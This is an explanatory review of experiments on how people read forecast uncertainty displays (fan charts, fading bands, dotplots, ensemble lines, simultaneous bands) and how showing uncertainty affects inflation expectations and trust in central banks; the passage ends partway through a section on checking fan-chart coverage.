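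Another question tested the shading more directly by asking whether outcomes near the forecast were more likely than outcomes farther away, which a dark centre should make obvious. About 68% of the public answered correctly with the fan chart, 60% with the single range and 59% with the box plot. The shading may have helped, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Among the experts, 87% answered correctly with the fan chart and 87% with the box plot, compared with 59% with the single range. The box plot has no shading, so the experts seem to have worked out the shape of the distribution from the second labelled level.

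A larger study also found that shading helped, but it did not find that shading beat plain intervals. *Communicating Data Uncertainty* (Galvão and Mitchell, 2022) reports two randomised trials, one with more than 3,000 UK adults and the other with more than 4,000. The uncertainty was about published GDP growth, which statisticians later revise, rather than about a forecast. A control group saw only the published figure, while other groups also saw the uncertainty described in words or displayed numerically. The benchmark, based on past revisions, was a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

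Numerical displays brought people's expectations closer to this benchmark than words did. In an earlier version of the paper, Galvão and Mitchell (2021) singled out intervals, density strips and bell curves as especially helpful, without ranking them. People can evidently learn something about the size of the uncertainty from a density strip, but they may learn just as much from an interval.

### Fading colour, shrinking circles and markers

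In their first study, Karagappa and colleagues tested five ways of showing uncertainty on line charts of a forecast over time: a plain band, overlapping bands for different intervals, a band of fading colour, circles that shrank as values became less likely, and markers whose colour became less saturated. The 94 participants had education ranging from high school to doctorates. With each display, they used a slider from 0 to 100 to make three estimates of the probability that the predicted value would fall within a given range.

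The coloured markers did significantly worse than each of the other displays, which did not differ significantly from one another, so fading colour did not do significantly better than the plain band. The markers came closest to testing shade alone, because they had no filled area whose size people could judge. Karagappa and colleagues suggest that the lack of a filled area is why the markers did worse.

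The second study involved 31 people from local health authorities, medicine and neuroscience. It left out the plain band, partly because that band had not done significantly better than the other displays, though neither had the fading band, which was kept. Participants did somewhat better with circles than with fading colour, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). Circles may have a small advantage because people judge area better than colour. But the second study did not compare circles with a plain band, and the paper's tests do not establish its claim that circles and fading performed best in the first study.

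Missing information was a larger problem. In about a third of the tasks in the second study, participants said they didn't have what they needed to make the estimate. Some couldn't connect an interval with a likelihood, and one suggested adding a calculator. Others wanted to know what the model assumed and how accurate its past forecasts had been. A smoother fade would not have met any of these needs. More numerate participants made smaller errors, which also varied less from person to person.

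Shading seems to affect which outcomes people consider plausible. In *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people in the US nine climate forecasts as separate lines. In some versions, lines with fewer similar forecasts nearby were fainter. The 796 people in the analysis chose either a point at or above the highest forecast or one slightly below it as the realistic upper limit for temperature.

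When the faintest lines had 26% opacity, people were less likely to choose the higher point. For forecasts that formed two clusters, the probability of choosing it fell by 23 percentage points. Only 2% of participants said they couldn't see the faintest lines, so most people saw them and gave them less weight. The effect was smaller and less certain when the faintest lines had 10% opacity, so people don't seem to read each shade as a particular amount of doubt. Fading did not help them recognise the overall shape of the distribution.

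### What a darker centre suggests

An earlier experiment in the same paper tested whether people could tell a distribution's shape from nested bands. Zou and colleagues analysed answers from 440 people, who saw a 95% band, a 95% band with a darker 50% band inside it, 9 separate lines, or 22 separate lines. The forecasts came from real climate models or from simulations with a bell shape, an even spread or two clusters. Participants picked the matching shape from a set of pictures.

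People who saw the nested bands often chose the bell shape when it was wrong. For evenly spread forecasts, people answered correctly 64 percentage points more often with the 22 lines than with the nested bands. Readers could have told the two shapes apart by comparing the bands' widths, because a 50% band is about 53% as wide as a 95% band for an even spread, compared with 34% for a normal distribution. But many people seem to have taken the darker centre as a sign of a peak.

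The comparison favoured the lines, because the answer pictures for the overall shape were also drawn as lines. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have matched the picture's style rather than its shape. Even when the forecasts really were bell-shaped, people who saw bands chose the bell less often than people who saw lines, which supports this explanation. The band group should have done well there if the only problem were that bands suggest a bell. The size of the lines' advantage is therefore doubtful, but two shades are clearly not enough to show most readers an unusual shape.

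### Judging distance and ignoring spread

Readers can also make mistakes by looking only at how far a value is from the centre. In the fantasy sports experiment, Kale and colleagues asked people how they had used the charts to judge whether a new player would improve their team's score. Of the 442 people who gave informative answers, 62% described using the distance between the two distributions without mentioning their spread, and 8% said they compared the distance with the spread.

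The distance between averages is misleading on its own because the chance of scoring more also depends on the spread. If the average score is 8 points higher with the new player and the standard deviation of the difference is 5 points, the team would score more with that player about 95% of the time. If the standard deviation is 15 points, as in the experiment's wider distributions, the chance is only 70%.

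On a forecast chart, the same habit would make the probabilities at different dates look more alike than they are. In the inflation example, 4% is 2 points above the centre at every date, but the chance of exceeding it is 2.3% at four quarters and 16% at sixteen. Someone who looked only at distance would miss this sevenfold increase. Labelled quantile lines make the change easier to see, because the upper edge of the 90% band is below 4% at four quarters and well above it at sixteen.

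None of the displays in this experiment used shading, so the experiment doesn't show whether a fade would change the habit. The analysis also relied on what people said they did, and 29% of them changed strategy partway through. But intervals and density curves both show spread, and few people with either display reported comparing it with distance, so showing the spread doesn't guarantee that people will use it.

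When the charts had no line at the mean, the 622 people in the main analysis misjudged probabilities by an average of 8.6 percentage points with quantile dotplots, 12.4 with density curves and 14.8 with intervals. A density curve shows the full distribution through its height, which is easier to read than shade, but it reduced the error by only 2.4 points compared with an interval.

Dots probably help because people can count them. Bhatt and colleagues report that in earlier research, people derived probabilities more accurately from quantile dotplots than from density plots. But *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) reports that a plot with 100 dots performed about the same as a density plot. Readers are unlikely to count 100 dots at a glance, and may treat them as a solid area. If 20 dots showed the forecast for inflation sixteen quarters ahead, one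 would lie above 5% inflation. A reader would then put the chance of inflation above that level at 1 in 20, or 5%, close to the true 6.7%. This works well for one date, but a row of dotplots for sixteen quarters would be crowded.

### Matching the display to the decision

One theory of visual communication predicts that people understand a chart better when its form matches the decision they have to make. Separate shapes such as bars should suit choices between categories, and continuous displays choices about amounts. An online experiment published in 2023 tested this with US influenza forecasts. Its 301 participants used a bar chart, a tree map (a rectangle divided into smaller ones), a density curve or a 90% interval to advise imaginary friends.

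Two of the decisions were about timing, such as when to send vaccination reminders. The other two were about amounts, such as how many patients a hospital should transfer before the flu peak. For each decision, participants had to read a value from the forecast and identify the range it should fall in. They could score up to eight points overall.

Matching made no detectable difference. The bar chart, which was also the most familiar display, had the highest average score for all four decisions. Its total was about 6.0 points, compared with 5.3 for the density curve and 4.6 for the interval. Despite these differences in understanding, participants were about equally confident with all four displays and gave similar advice.

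People who said they knew their display well scored lower but felt more confident, and so did people with a medical background. Readers' confidence is therefore poor evidence that they can read a chart. Both groups may have read the charts too quickly, or some careless participants may have claimed experience they didn't have, since a third of this online sample reported a medical background.

### Where shade is enough

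Shading without numbers can be enough when readers only need a rough ranking of how likely outcomes are at one date. For example, they don't need a quantile line to judge whether 2% inflation is more likely than 4% next year.

Readers need labels to judge the chance that an outcome will fall within a range or pass a threshold. The best levels to label depend on the decision. In the insurance example, the upper edge of a 90% band suits a break-even chance of 5%, but a break-even chance of 10% requires an 80% band. A 99% band would not help with either decision.

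Readers also need quantile lines or numbers to compare risks between dates, because the visible edge of a fade can mark a different probability at each date. If many readers care about one threshold, the chart maker can print the probability beside it, for example "7% chance of inflation above 5%". Such labels are probably worth testing first, because fewer than half of the public answered the probability question about the speedometer correctly, even with probabilities printed on the dials.

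Karagappa and colleagues propose an online chart with two horizontal lines that readers can move. The chart would calculate the chance of an outcome between the lines. A hospital manager could set the upper line at the number of available beds and see the chance that the number needed stays below it. The researchers have not tested this design, but it would spare people the calculation they found hardest.

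## How does showing uncertainty affect expectations and trust?

People can understand a forecast band and still respond in a way the central bank doesn't want. If the band shows that the forecast could easily be wrong, they may give the forecast less weight when forming their own inflation expectations. Economists call expectations anchored when they stay close to a particular value, which in experiments on forecast displays is usually the published forecast.

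Central banks care about anchoring because expected inflation can help cause actual inflation. Workers who expect prices to rise by 5% ask for bigger pay rises, and firms that expect higher costs raise their prices sooner.

A band might weaken anchoring by showing people that the central bank's forecast is less certain than they had assumed. Rholes and Petersen (2020), in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, describe a person who averages their own forecast with the bank's, weighting each by its precision (one divided by the variance). Suppose this person expects inflation of 4% in a year's time, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the bank forecasts 2%. If the bank publishes only the 2%, the person might guess that its standard deviation is 0.5 points. The bank's forecast then has a precision of 4, compared with 1 for the person's own, and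 the new expectation is (4 × 2% + 1 × 4%)/5, or 2.4%. If the bank also publishes the 90% band from the inflation example, 0.4% to 3.6%, the person can work out that the standard deviation is 1 point. The two forecasts then have equal weight, and the new expectation is 3%.

The band moved this person away from the bank's forecast by correcting a mistake about its reliability. It also affects how they would judge a later error. If inflation turns out to be 4%, someone who assumed a standard deviation of 0.5 points would have expected an error that large about once in 16,000 forecasts, and may well stop listening to the bank. Someone who assumed 1 point would have expected it about once in 22. A band could therefore weaken anchoring at first but protect it later. In a talk on central bank communication, McMahon (2025) listed this as a trade-off between "influence today" and "influence tomorrow".

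### An economy in a laboratory

Rholes and Petersen tested the first half of this trade-off at Simon Fraser University in Canada, just before the pandemic. Participants in groups of seven forecast inflation one and two periods ahead in a simulated economy, and earned more for accurate forecasts. Each group completed two runs of 30 periods. The group's median forecasts helped determine inflation. A 1-point rise in the median forecast for the next period raised current inflation by 1.54 points, but a rise in the forecast for the period after that lowered it.

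Some groups saw no forecast from the central bank. Others saw a point forecast for the next five periods, and the rest saw the same forecast with a band extending one standard deviation either side. The instructions said that the band would contain inflation about 66% of the time.

Rholes and Petersen measured the share of people's forecasts that were within 0.05 percentage points of the bank's. It was about 15% in groups that saw no published forecast and 41% in groups that saw the point forecast. In groups that saw the band, it was 34% for the next period and 37% for the one after, so the band reduced the 26-point gain by 4 to 7 points.

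Adding the band reduced use of the bank's forecast more when each participant had their own economy. In that version, 36% of forecasts matched the point forecast when it appeared alone and about 24% when it came with the band. People in groups had an extra reason to copy the bank, because inflation would move towards its forecast if the others copied it too. This seems to have offset part of the band's effect.

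The weaker anchoring did not make inflation detectably less stable in the groups. But the experiment had only six groups for each type of forecast, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

Rholes and Petersen also see a drawback in the band making people less sure of their own forecasts. On average, people expected to be wrong by about 0.20 points with the point forecast, 0.33 with the band and 0.30 with no published forecast. Rholes and Petersen call all three groups overconfident because they think a rational forecaster would have answered 1.13 points. However, 1.13 points is the standard deviation of the shocks to demand in the simulated economy, and by the paper's own equations, inflation moves only about a quarter as much as demand if everyone forecasts rationally. The right answer was therefore about 0.28 points for the next period and 0.32 for the one after. By that standard,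 people who saw only the point forecast were too confident, and those who saw the band expected errors of about the right size.

The same researchers repeated the experiment after the pandemic began. In *Macroeconomic expectations, central bank communication, and background uncertainty*, Petersen and Rholes (2022) report that people had become less tolerant of very precise forecasts, while forecasts that showed uncertainty had become more effective. Participants also reacted more strongly than before to the bank's errors if it had given a precise forecast, but not if it had shown uncertainty. Some of the later sessions were online, which also affected how people used the forecasts, so the pandemic may not explain the whole change. Still, these results support the second half of the trade-off, that showing a band helps keep expectations anchored after the bank's forecast turns out wrong.

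### Canadian households

Outside the laboratory, showing people a forecast range did no harm at first. *Communicating Inflation Uncertainty and Household Expectations* (Kostyshyna and Petersen, 2023), a Bank of Canada staff paper, describes a survey of 5,000 Canadian households in April and May 2020. Inflation was 1.9% at the time, but people expected 7% to 8% over the next year. They also thought the Bank of Canada's inflation target was 6.7%, when it was 2%.

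Kostyshyna and Petersen randomly divided the households into eight groups of about 630 people. One group received no information. Another learned the Bank's inflation forecast of 2%, and a third learned the same forecast with a 95% interval. Four groups learned either the Bank's target or the average professional forecast, with or without a range, and the last group learned the past year's inflation.

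Every kind of information lowered people's expectations immediately, and adding a range did not reduce the effect. People who saw the Bank's forecast with its interval were as likely to answer exactly 2% as people who saw only the number, and 5 percentage points more likely to answer within the interval. The exception was the professional forecast of 1.7%, which people were about 6 percentage points less likely to repeat when it came with a range. Kostyshyna and Petersen suggest that people chose 2% instead because it was a round number inside the range.

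McMahon and colleagues cite this survey as evidence that point forecasts anchor expectations better at first, but the survey found no such general advantage.

The survey's main evidence against ranges comes from a follow-up six months later. By then, only the two groups that had seen a forecast as a single number still showed an effect. Compared with the group that had received no information, their expectations had fallen by 0.56 points (the Bank's forecast) and 0.65 points (the professional forecast). Kostyshyna and Petersen conclude that precise forecasts have a longer-lasting effect.

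This effect may not be real, because the same two groups had started with higher expectations than the uninformed group, by 0.72 and 0.58 points. The results would look much the same if everyone had forgotten the information and the groups' expectations had drifted back together. Kostyshyna and Petersen also found that single numbers had a lasting effect on people with the least education, lowering their expectations by about 1.3 points, and that ranges cancelled most of this effect. This finding is a better reason for caution, though it is one of many subgroup comparisons in the paper.

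Ranges also weakened the link between expected inflation and spending. Among people who saw single numbers, those who expected 1 point more inflation planned to increase their spending by an extra 0.32 points, compared with about 0.14 points among people who saw ranges. Kostyshyna and Petersen see this as a drawback, because central banks try to influence spending through expectations. But it was the ranges for the target and the professional forecast that weakened the link. Adding an interval to the Bank's own forecast strengthened it, so this result is a poor argument against forecast bands.

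### What happens after a miss

The second part of the staff study by McMahon and colleagues followed people's expectations through a forecast error. About 800 people from a sample representative of the UK each did the experiment twice, giving about 1,600 observations. Each time, they saw 12 years of inflation in an invented economy and the central bank's past forecasts, then went through four stages.

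1. Participants forecast inflation for the next three years and gave a range for each year.
2. They saw the central bank's forecast and could revise their answers. Each person saw a point forecast in one run and a "fan" covering either 70% or 90% of outcomes in the other.
3. They learned the first year's inflation, which differed from the bank's forecast by a small or large amount in a random direction. They could then revise their answers for the other two years.
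4. They saw the bank's updated forecast, in the same format as before, and could revise their answers again.

McMahon and colleagues measured anchoring by how close participants' forecasts for the third year were to the bank's. Before participants saw the bank's forecast, 65% of their forecasts were within half a point of it. The share rose to 90% once they saw it, then fell back to 65% after the bank's forecasting error. The updated forecast raised it to 84%.

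The direction of the miss made a large difference. Suppose the bank expects inflation to fall from 4% to 2% over three years. If inflation rises to 5% in the first year, it has moved away from the final forecast of 2%, and people may doubt it will ever get there. A surprise fall to 3% is also a miss, but it makes 2% look more plausible. The table shows how fans changed the average distance from the bank's forecast, compared with point forecasts. It also gives results for the first run alone, when nobody had yet seen the other format. Asterisks mark differences that are significant at the 5% level.

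| When people gave their forecast | Both runs (points) | First run only (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the miss | 0.03 farther* | 0.05 farther* |
| After any miss | 0.01 closer | 0.02 farther |
| After a miss away from the bank's final forecast | 0.05 closer* | No difference |
| After a large miss of that kind | 0.12 closer* | 0.06 closer |
| After a large upward miss of that kind | 0.25 closer* | 0.15 closer* |
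| After the updated forecast | 0.01 farther | 0.04 farther |

McMahon and colleagues compare the fan to an insurance policy, with a small loss at the start and a large benefit after the worst misses. They say the benefit is about five times the loss, comparing 0.26 points with 0.05. But the loss of 0.05 matches the first run, where the benefit was only 0.15, or three times the loss. The estimates are imprecise, so the benefit may have been smaller in the first run by chance.

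Whether fans improve anchoring on average depends on how often the worst misses happen, which are large upward misses away from the final forecast. Over both runs, the expectations of people who saw fans were about 0.25 points closer to the bank's forecast after these misses and 0.03 points farther from it after all others. Fans would therefore improve anchoring on average if more than about one miss in ten were of the worst kind. In the first run alone, expectations were 0.15 points closer after the worst misses and 0.05 points farther after the others, so more than one miss in four would have to be of the worst kind.

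The benefit was also short-lived. McMahon and colleagues write in their conclusion that it persisted after the updated forecast, but their estimates show no significant difference at that stage, even after the worst misses. This may be partly because the experiment paid people for accuracy, so they had good reason to read the new forecast. McMahon and colleagues point out that members of the public might stop paying attention to a central bank after a bad miss. If fan charts prevent that, their benefit could last longer in practice.

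However, the invented central bank was unusually trustworthy. Its forecasts were unbiased and the best possible with the information available, and its 90% fan contained 90% of simulated outcomes. Staying close to its forecast after a miss was therefore always sensible. With a real central bank, a large miss might mean that its model of the economy is wrong. People would then be right to move away from its forecast, and a display that kept them close to it would make their expectations worse.

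These "fans" may have been interval bands rather than fan charts, because McMahon and colleagues describe each one as a single interval, of either 70% or 90%. Rholes and Petersen also used a single band, and Kostyshyna and Petersen used a single range around each number. These experiments compare showing uncertainty with hiding it, so a central bank can't use them to choose between several shades, a smooth fade and one hard edge.

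### How wide people make their own ranges

People in the staff study were far too sure of their own forecasts. They were asked for a range that would "almost certainly include the true value". At the second stage, those who saw a point forecast gave ranges for the third year that averaged about 1 percentage point wide. But the middle half of past inflation rates in the invented economy spanned 1.25 points. If inflation followed a normal distribution with that spread, a range with a 99% chance of containing it would be nearly 5 points wide.

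Seeing a 90% fan widened people's ranges by about 0.12 points, and by about 0.18 points when inflation came in well above the bank's final forecast. Seeing a 70% fan made little difference. McMahon and colleagues conclude that wide fans help people learn how uncertain inflation is. The improvement is very small, though. Even with a 90% fan, the average range was still narrower than the middle half of past outcomes.

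The payment rule may have caused some of this apparent overconfidence. Participants earned money when inflation fell inside their range, and more if the range was narrow. Someone trying to earn the most would therefore accept some risk of missing, regardless of the instructions.

The width of the fan had no clear effect on anchoring. After the worst misses, people's expectations were 0.24 points closer to the bank's forecast with the 70% fan and 0.26 points closer with the 90% fan. For a central bank that plans to publish only one interval, 90% is a better choice than 70%, because it keeps expectations anchored about as well and gives people a slightly better idea of the uncertainty.

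### Trust in the number and trust in its source

Central banks may also worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this concern, including a replication whose plan was published in advance. According to *Paper Summary*, by the research group AI Impacts, when a statement gave its uncertainty in numbers, people became less confident in the figure but did not lose trust in its source.

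Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) wrote in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* that a growing body of research suggests openness about statistical uncertainty does not undermine credibility. They were less sure that this would hold for a subject as uncertain as COVID-19.

The difference between trusting a number and trusting its source helps explain the laboratory results. Rholes and Petersen say the band reduced the central bank's "credibility", but they measured credibility by how many people copied the bank's point forecast. Someone who thinks the bank is honest and competent might still move away from its 2% forecast after learning that the standard deviation is 1 point, as the person in the calculation at the start of this section did. Less copying is a problem for a bank that wants everyone to expect 2%, but it isn't evidence that people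 trust the bank less.

The trust experiments are a limited guide to forecasts because they were about facts and statistics, such as a published estimate, and readers seldom find out how far an estimate was from the truth. Readers can compare an inflation forecast with the outcome within a few years. A better test would ask people what inflation they expect, and how much they trust the bank before and after a forecast turns out wrong.

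## What do bands fail to show?

Forecasters compute most bands separately for each date. A 90% band therefore has a 90% chance of containing inflation in any one quarter, but a smaller chance of containing it in every quarter. If the errors in twelve quarters were independent, the chance that the band contains inflation in all twelve would be 0.9^12, or about 28%.

Forecast errors are rarely independent. In the inflation example, each quarter's error includes all the earlier shocks, so if inflation is unexpectedly high in one quarter, it will probably be unexpectedly high in the next. An average of 1.2 of the twelve quarters fall outside the band whether or not errors are correlated, but correlation concentrates the misses in fewer paths. With independent errors, 72% of paths leave the band at some point, for an average of 1.7 quarters, while in the inflation example only about 36% leave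 it, for an average of 3.3 quarters. Three misses in a row are therefore weaker evidence of a bad band than they would be if errors were independent.

### Bands for the whole path

A simultaneous band has a stated chance of containing the whole path. To make one, the forecaster multiplies the standard deviation at each date by a number larger than the usual 1.64. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) describes two ways to choose this number for confidence bands, and both also work for forecasts.

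The Bonferroni method divides the permitted 10% chance of a miss equally among the twelve quarters, which gives a 99.2% interval for each. It ignores correlation, so the band is usually wider than necessary, especially for time series, as *Model-free Bootstrap Prediction Regions for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) points out. The sup-t method accounts for correlation by using the largest deviation along each path. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) explains how to do this with simulated paths. The forecaster finds the point where each path is farthest from the centre, measured in standard deviations for that date, and picks the multiplier that 90% of these largest deviations don't exceed. The table shows the results for the inflation example.

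| Method | Multiplier | Band at 4 quarters | Band at 12 quarters | Chance of containing all 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date by date | 1.64 | 0.4% to 3.6% | −0.8% to 4.8% | 64% |
| Sup-t | 2.30 | −0.3% to 4.3% | −2.0% to 6.0% | 90% |
| Bonferroni | 2.64 | −0.6% to 4.6% | −2.6% to 6.6% | 96% |

Someone setting a wage for next year needs the date-by-date band, because the simultaneous band would make that year look too uncertain. Perez-Diaz and colleagues give the example of a dam manager planning a week of water releases, who needs a band that holds on all seven days. They also warn that a band made from simulated paths is only as good as the model, so forecasters should check it against data that weren't used to fit the model.

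### Peaks, turns and thresholds

Some probabilities depend on the whole path of a forecast, and readers can't work them out from the distributions for each date, even if those are perfect. In the inflation example, the chance of inflation above 5% sixteen quarters ahead is 6.7%, but the chance of it passing 5% in at least one of the sixteen quarters is about 10%. If the errors had the same spread at each date but were independent, that second chance would be about 34%. Both cases would produce the same fan chart. A firm whose loan becomes repayable if inflation passes 5% in any quarter therefore can't tell from the chart whether its risk is about 10% or about 34%.

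Bands can also hide a peak. Suppose a hospital expects a wave of flu but doesn't know when it will come. In half of the simulated paths, the number of patients peaks at 150 in week 3 and falls steadily to 50 by week 7. In the other half, it rises steadily from 50 in week 3 to 150 in week 7. The average is 100 patients every week. If a chart maker fits a normal distribution to each week's values and shades the band accordingly, it will be darkest at 100. But the paths are at 100 only in week 5, when the two groups cross.

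The hospital has 130 beds. The centre of the band stays below that number, and the chance of a shortage never exceeds 50% in any week, yet every path includes a shortage. The centre is also flat, although every path has a sharp peak. Perez-Diaz and colleagues note that a line joining the averages is generally smoother than any predicted path, because averaging cancels out rapid changes.

Density shading based on the simulated values would keep the two groups visible, as in the blowfly forecast. It still wouldn't show that a hospital full in week 3 will be quiet in week 7, which matters to a manager deciding how long to hire extra nurses. It also wouldn't show whether the early and late waves are two possibilities within one model or the forecasts of two modelling teams who disagree about how the virus spreads.

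### Drawing the paths as lines

An ensemble plot would show the hospital manager both waves and the height and timing of their peaks. It can also help people judge probabilities. In *Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions*, non-experts predicted how long a three-month-old baby would be at age two, compared with other children. The forecast came from the growth records of 20 similar children. Some participants saw all 20 growth curves, and others saw one of six displays of the curves' average and standard deviation.

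People's answers had the smallest average error with the 20 curves. People consistently gave lower probability estimates with the curves than with the summary displays, so the curves may have done better partly because they offset people's usual overestimates. Less numerate people made larger errors.

The main drawback of an ensemble plot is that people focus on single lines. *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 500 people each. Many participants tried to average the forecasts by eye, but others picked one forecast and ignored the rest. Some relied on features with no special meaning, such as the point where two forecasts crossed. The displays included intervals and density plots as well as lines, so people can also focus on one forecast when each has its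 own band.

The first forecast line people see can influence them too much. In *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making*, Matzen, Stites and colleagues asked 192 people to decide whether to shut off a power line before high winds could start a fire. Participants saw one wind forecast and could add up to 19 more. When extra forecasts were free, they typically looked at five or six, and the order made little difference. When each extra forecast cost one cent, people were much more likely to decide from the first one alone, and they made worse decisions if it was the highest or lowest. Readers who only glance at a chart may behave more like the people who had to pay.

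### How many lines to show

Two studies of COVID-19 forecasts suggest showing fewer than ten lines. In *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2022), 200 people rated their trust in forecasts of US deaths on a scale from 0 to 100. Trust rose with the number of lines and levelled off at six to nine. A 95% interval was the most trusted display, rated about 20 points higher than nine lines. But this trust depended little on the stated probability. When another 800 people saw the same interval labelled 25%, 50%, 95% or 99%, trust stayed high even at 25% and 50%.

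People who saw the interval were also among the least likely to predict that deaths would fall, and deaths did fall by 32% over the next two weeks. This is weak evidence against intervals, because all the charts were for a single date. The median forecast did about as badly as the interval, so people may have read both correctly and been misled by a poor forecast. In a further experiment, adding a single line showing a worst-case forecast made people less likely to predict a fall.

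*Striking a Balance* (2026), by some of the same researchers, used forecasts from five dates, with 24 to 44 models at each. In one display, software sorted the forecasts into eight groups by their final values and drew one line from each group. The first experiment compared this display with a plot of all the lines, a 95% interval and four other displays. Its 695 participants predicted the number of deaths four weeks ahead and gave a range of possible outcomes.

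The eight lines reduced the average error by about 16% compared with showing every line, and people were less surprised when they saw the actual outcome. However, the researchers tested the eight lines seven weeks after the other displays, on a younger group. A second experiment, with 389 people, compared four displays at the same time and found a smaller reduction in error of about 11%, which was only just statistically significant. Surprise fell by about as much as before.

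The 95% interval conveyed the range less well than showing all the lines. In the first experiment, the odds that a person's range included the actual outcome were about 45% lower with the interval, although the ranges were about equally wide. But on most of the five dates, the outcome differed from what the models as a group had predicted, which favoured displays that kept the outlying forecasts visible. On the date when most models were right, all the displays worked well.

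Shading the lines seems to have made people focus on them more. One display merged similar forecasts and drew the paths that more models agreed on darker. One participant said they used the highest and lowest of the darkest lines as the limits of their range. The odds that people's ranges included the outcome were about 40% lower with this display than with all the plain lines. When the researchers removed the shading in the second experiment, people did better than with all the plain lines, though partly because they gave much wider ranges. They also trusted the unshaded version less.

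### Separate forecasts or one combined forecast

A combined forecast gives readers one answer but hides disagreement between models. Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff (2025), in *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts*, tested how this affects the advice people give. The 309 participants saw ten COVID-19 case forecasts collected by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a single forecast based on the medians of the ten, or both. Each forecast had its own 50% and 95% intervals, and two of the ten reached much higher than the rest. Participants gave a 95% interval for next week's cases per 100,000 people and advised friends on whether to send their unvaccinated child to school. The friends wanted to keep the child at home if cases passed 300.

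| Display seen first | Average width of people's intervals | Advised sending the child to school |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate forecasts | 414 cases | 37.5% |
| Combined forecast | 256 cases | 49.0% |
| Both | 305 cases | 55.4% |

People who had seen only one display then saw the other as well. Those who started with the separate forecasts narrowed their intervals to an average of 296 cases, and those who started with the combined forecast widened theirs to 403. Yang and colleagues attribute the differences to the two high forecasts. A second study, in which 316 people made a decision about flu vaccination, supports this. People gave wider intervals when the separate forecasts appeared in order of width, which made the high ones stand out.

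Yang and colleagues recommend showing both displays by default, which is sensible because few people will click a link to find the disagreement. But in the first study, seeing the second display hardly changed anyone's advice, so people who started with the separate forecasts remained the most cautious. If a website can show only one display at a time, the one it shows first may determine what people do.

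### Doubt about the model

Disagreement between models suggests that any one of them may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster's model predicts 2% inflation four quarters ahead, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and a rival model predicts 4% with the same standard deviation. If the rival model is right, the forecaster's 90% band has only a 36% chance of containing the outcome.

A band based on past errors reflects some of the risk that the forecasting model will fail, but not kinds of failure that haven't happened yet. It also doesn't widen when forecasters have a new reason to doubt their model, unless they adjust it using their judgement. Central banks can use scenarios to describe such risks without giving them a probability.

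Averaging the models doesn't fully solve the problem. *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025) gives the example of three weather apps that put the chance of rain at 60%, 30% and 25%. The average is 38%, but a fourth app that copied the third would lower it to 35% without adding information. Some decision theorists therefore advise giving extra weight to the worst case.

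Sarma and colleagues tested how people act when forecasts of overnight temperature disagree. Participants decided whether to spend $1,000 on blankets for alpacas or risk losing $5,000 if the temperature fell below freezing. Some saw each forecast as a separate curve, and others saw only the outer bounds. When the forecasts were evenly spread, both groups gave more weight to the worst case than to the best. When most of the separate curves were close together, people tended to follow the cluster and discount the outlier.

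In the COVID-19 study, by contrast, outliers made people more cautious. The displays may explain the difference, since an unusually tall interval stands out in a row of ten, while a lone curve is easy to dismiss next to a dense cluster. Discounting an outlier is reasonable if the other models are independent, but not if they all share a mistaken assumption. Showing only the bounds prevents readers from treating the number of similar models as a probability, but also hides real agreement.

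### Showing the forecaster's confidence

Forecasters can also state how much they trust the forecast. Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, tested ways of doing this in three experiments with 923 people. As in the earlier wind study, participants decided whether to shut off a power line, this time using a chart with a 50% interval for wind speed over the next hour. The bonuses and penalties made shutting off the power worthwhile if the chance of dangerous wind was above 35%.

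In the first experiment, forecasts came with a caption saying the forecasters' confidence was high, a caption saying it was low, or no caption. The low-confidence caption made people more likely to shut off the power when the chance of dangerous wind was 25%, but less likely when it was 50% or 75%. It therefore made them less decisive, whereas people in *Uncertain About Uncertainty* became more cautious. The high-confidence caption made little difference compared with no caption, so readers may assume that forecasters are confident unless told otherwise.

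The other experiments replaced the plain caption with visual signals. Some people saw icons under the chart that varied in colour, transparency or blur, next to the written confidence level. Others saw an interval that varied in colour or transparency, or that had a blurred, fog-like grey edge that was darker when confidence was lower. The researchers added fog because blurring the interval itself would have made it look wider.

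Colour in both positions, blurred icons and a transparent interval all worked about as well as text. With transparent icons and fog, low confidence made people especially cautious when the risk was low, but made less difference than with the other signals when the risk was high. These differences come from exploratory comparisons, and the planned test found no evidence that the type of signal changed the overall pattern. People strongly associated the red, yellow and green colours with danger, so a red interval could alarm them even when the forecast is for calm weather. They also rated fog as a poorer sign of uncertainty than blurred icons, perhaps because its dark edge looked solid. Showing a medium level of confidence added little, since people often treated it like high confidence.

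Fygenson and colleagues did not directly test whether people mistake this kind of fading for probability. If participants had thought a more transparent interval meant dangerous wind was less likely, they should have left the power on more often at every level of risk. Instead, they followed the same pattern as with text, so most of them probably understood the signal. But they had read instructions explaining it, and the interval had no other shading. Fading can't show both probability density and confidence, so if a chart already uses it for density, a forecaster should state low confidence in words.

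## Have published fan charts earned their place?

Anyone can check a published fan chart by waiting for the outcomes and counting how many fall inside each band. The Bank of England has published fan charts since 1996, and in 2024 a review for the Bank recommended abolishing them. People have since argued about whether the probabilities were right and whether readers needed them.

### How much a short record can prove

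Suppose a 90% band really has a 90% chance of containing each outcome, and the forecaster has made 20 independent forecasts. On average, two outcomes will fall outside the band. The chance of exactly k misses is the number of ways to choose k forecasts out of 20, times 0.1^k × 0.9^(20 − k). Adding this up for zero to three misses gives 87%, so four or more misses happen about 13% of the time even though nothing is wrong with the band. A band whose true coverage is only 80% can also look fine, because it has a 41% chance of three misses or fewer.

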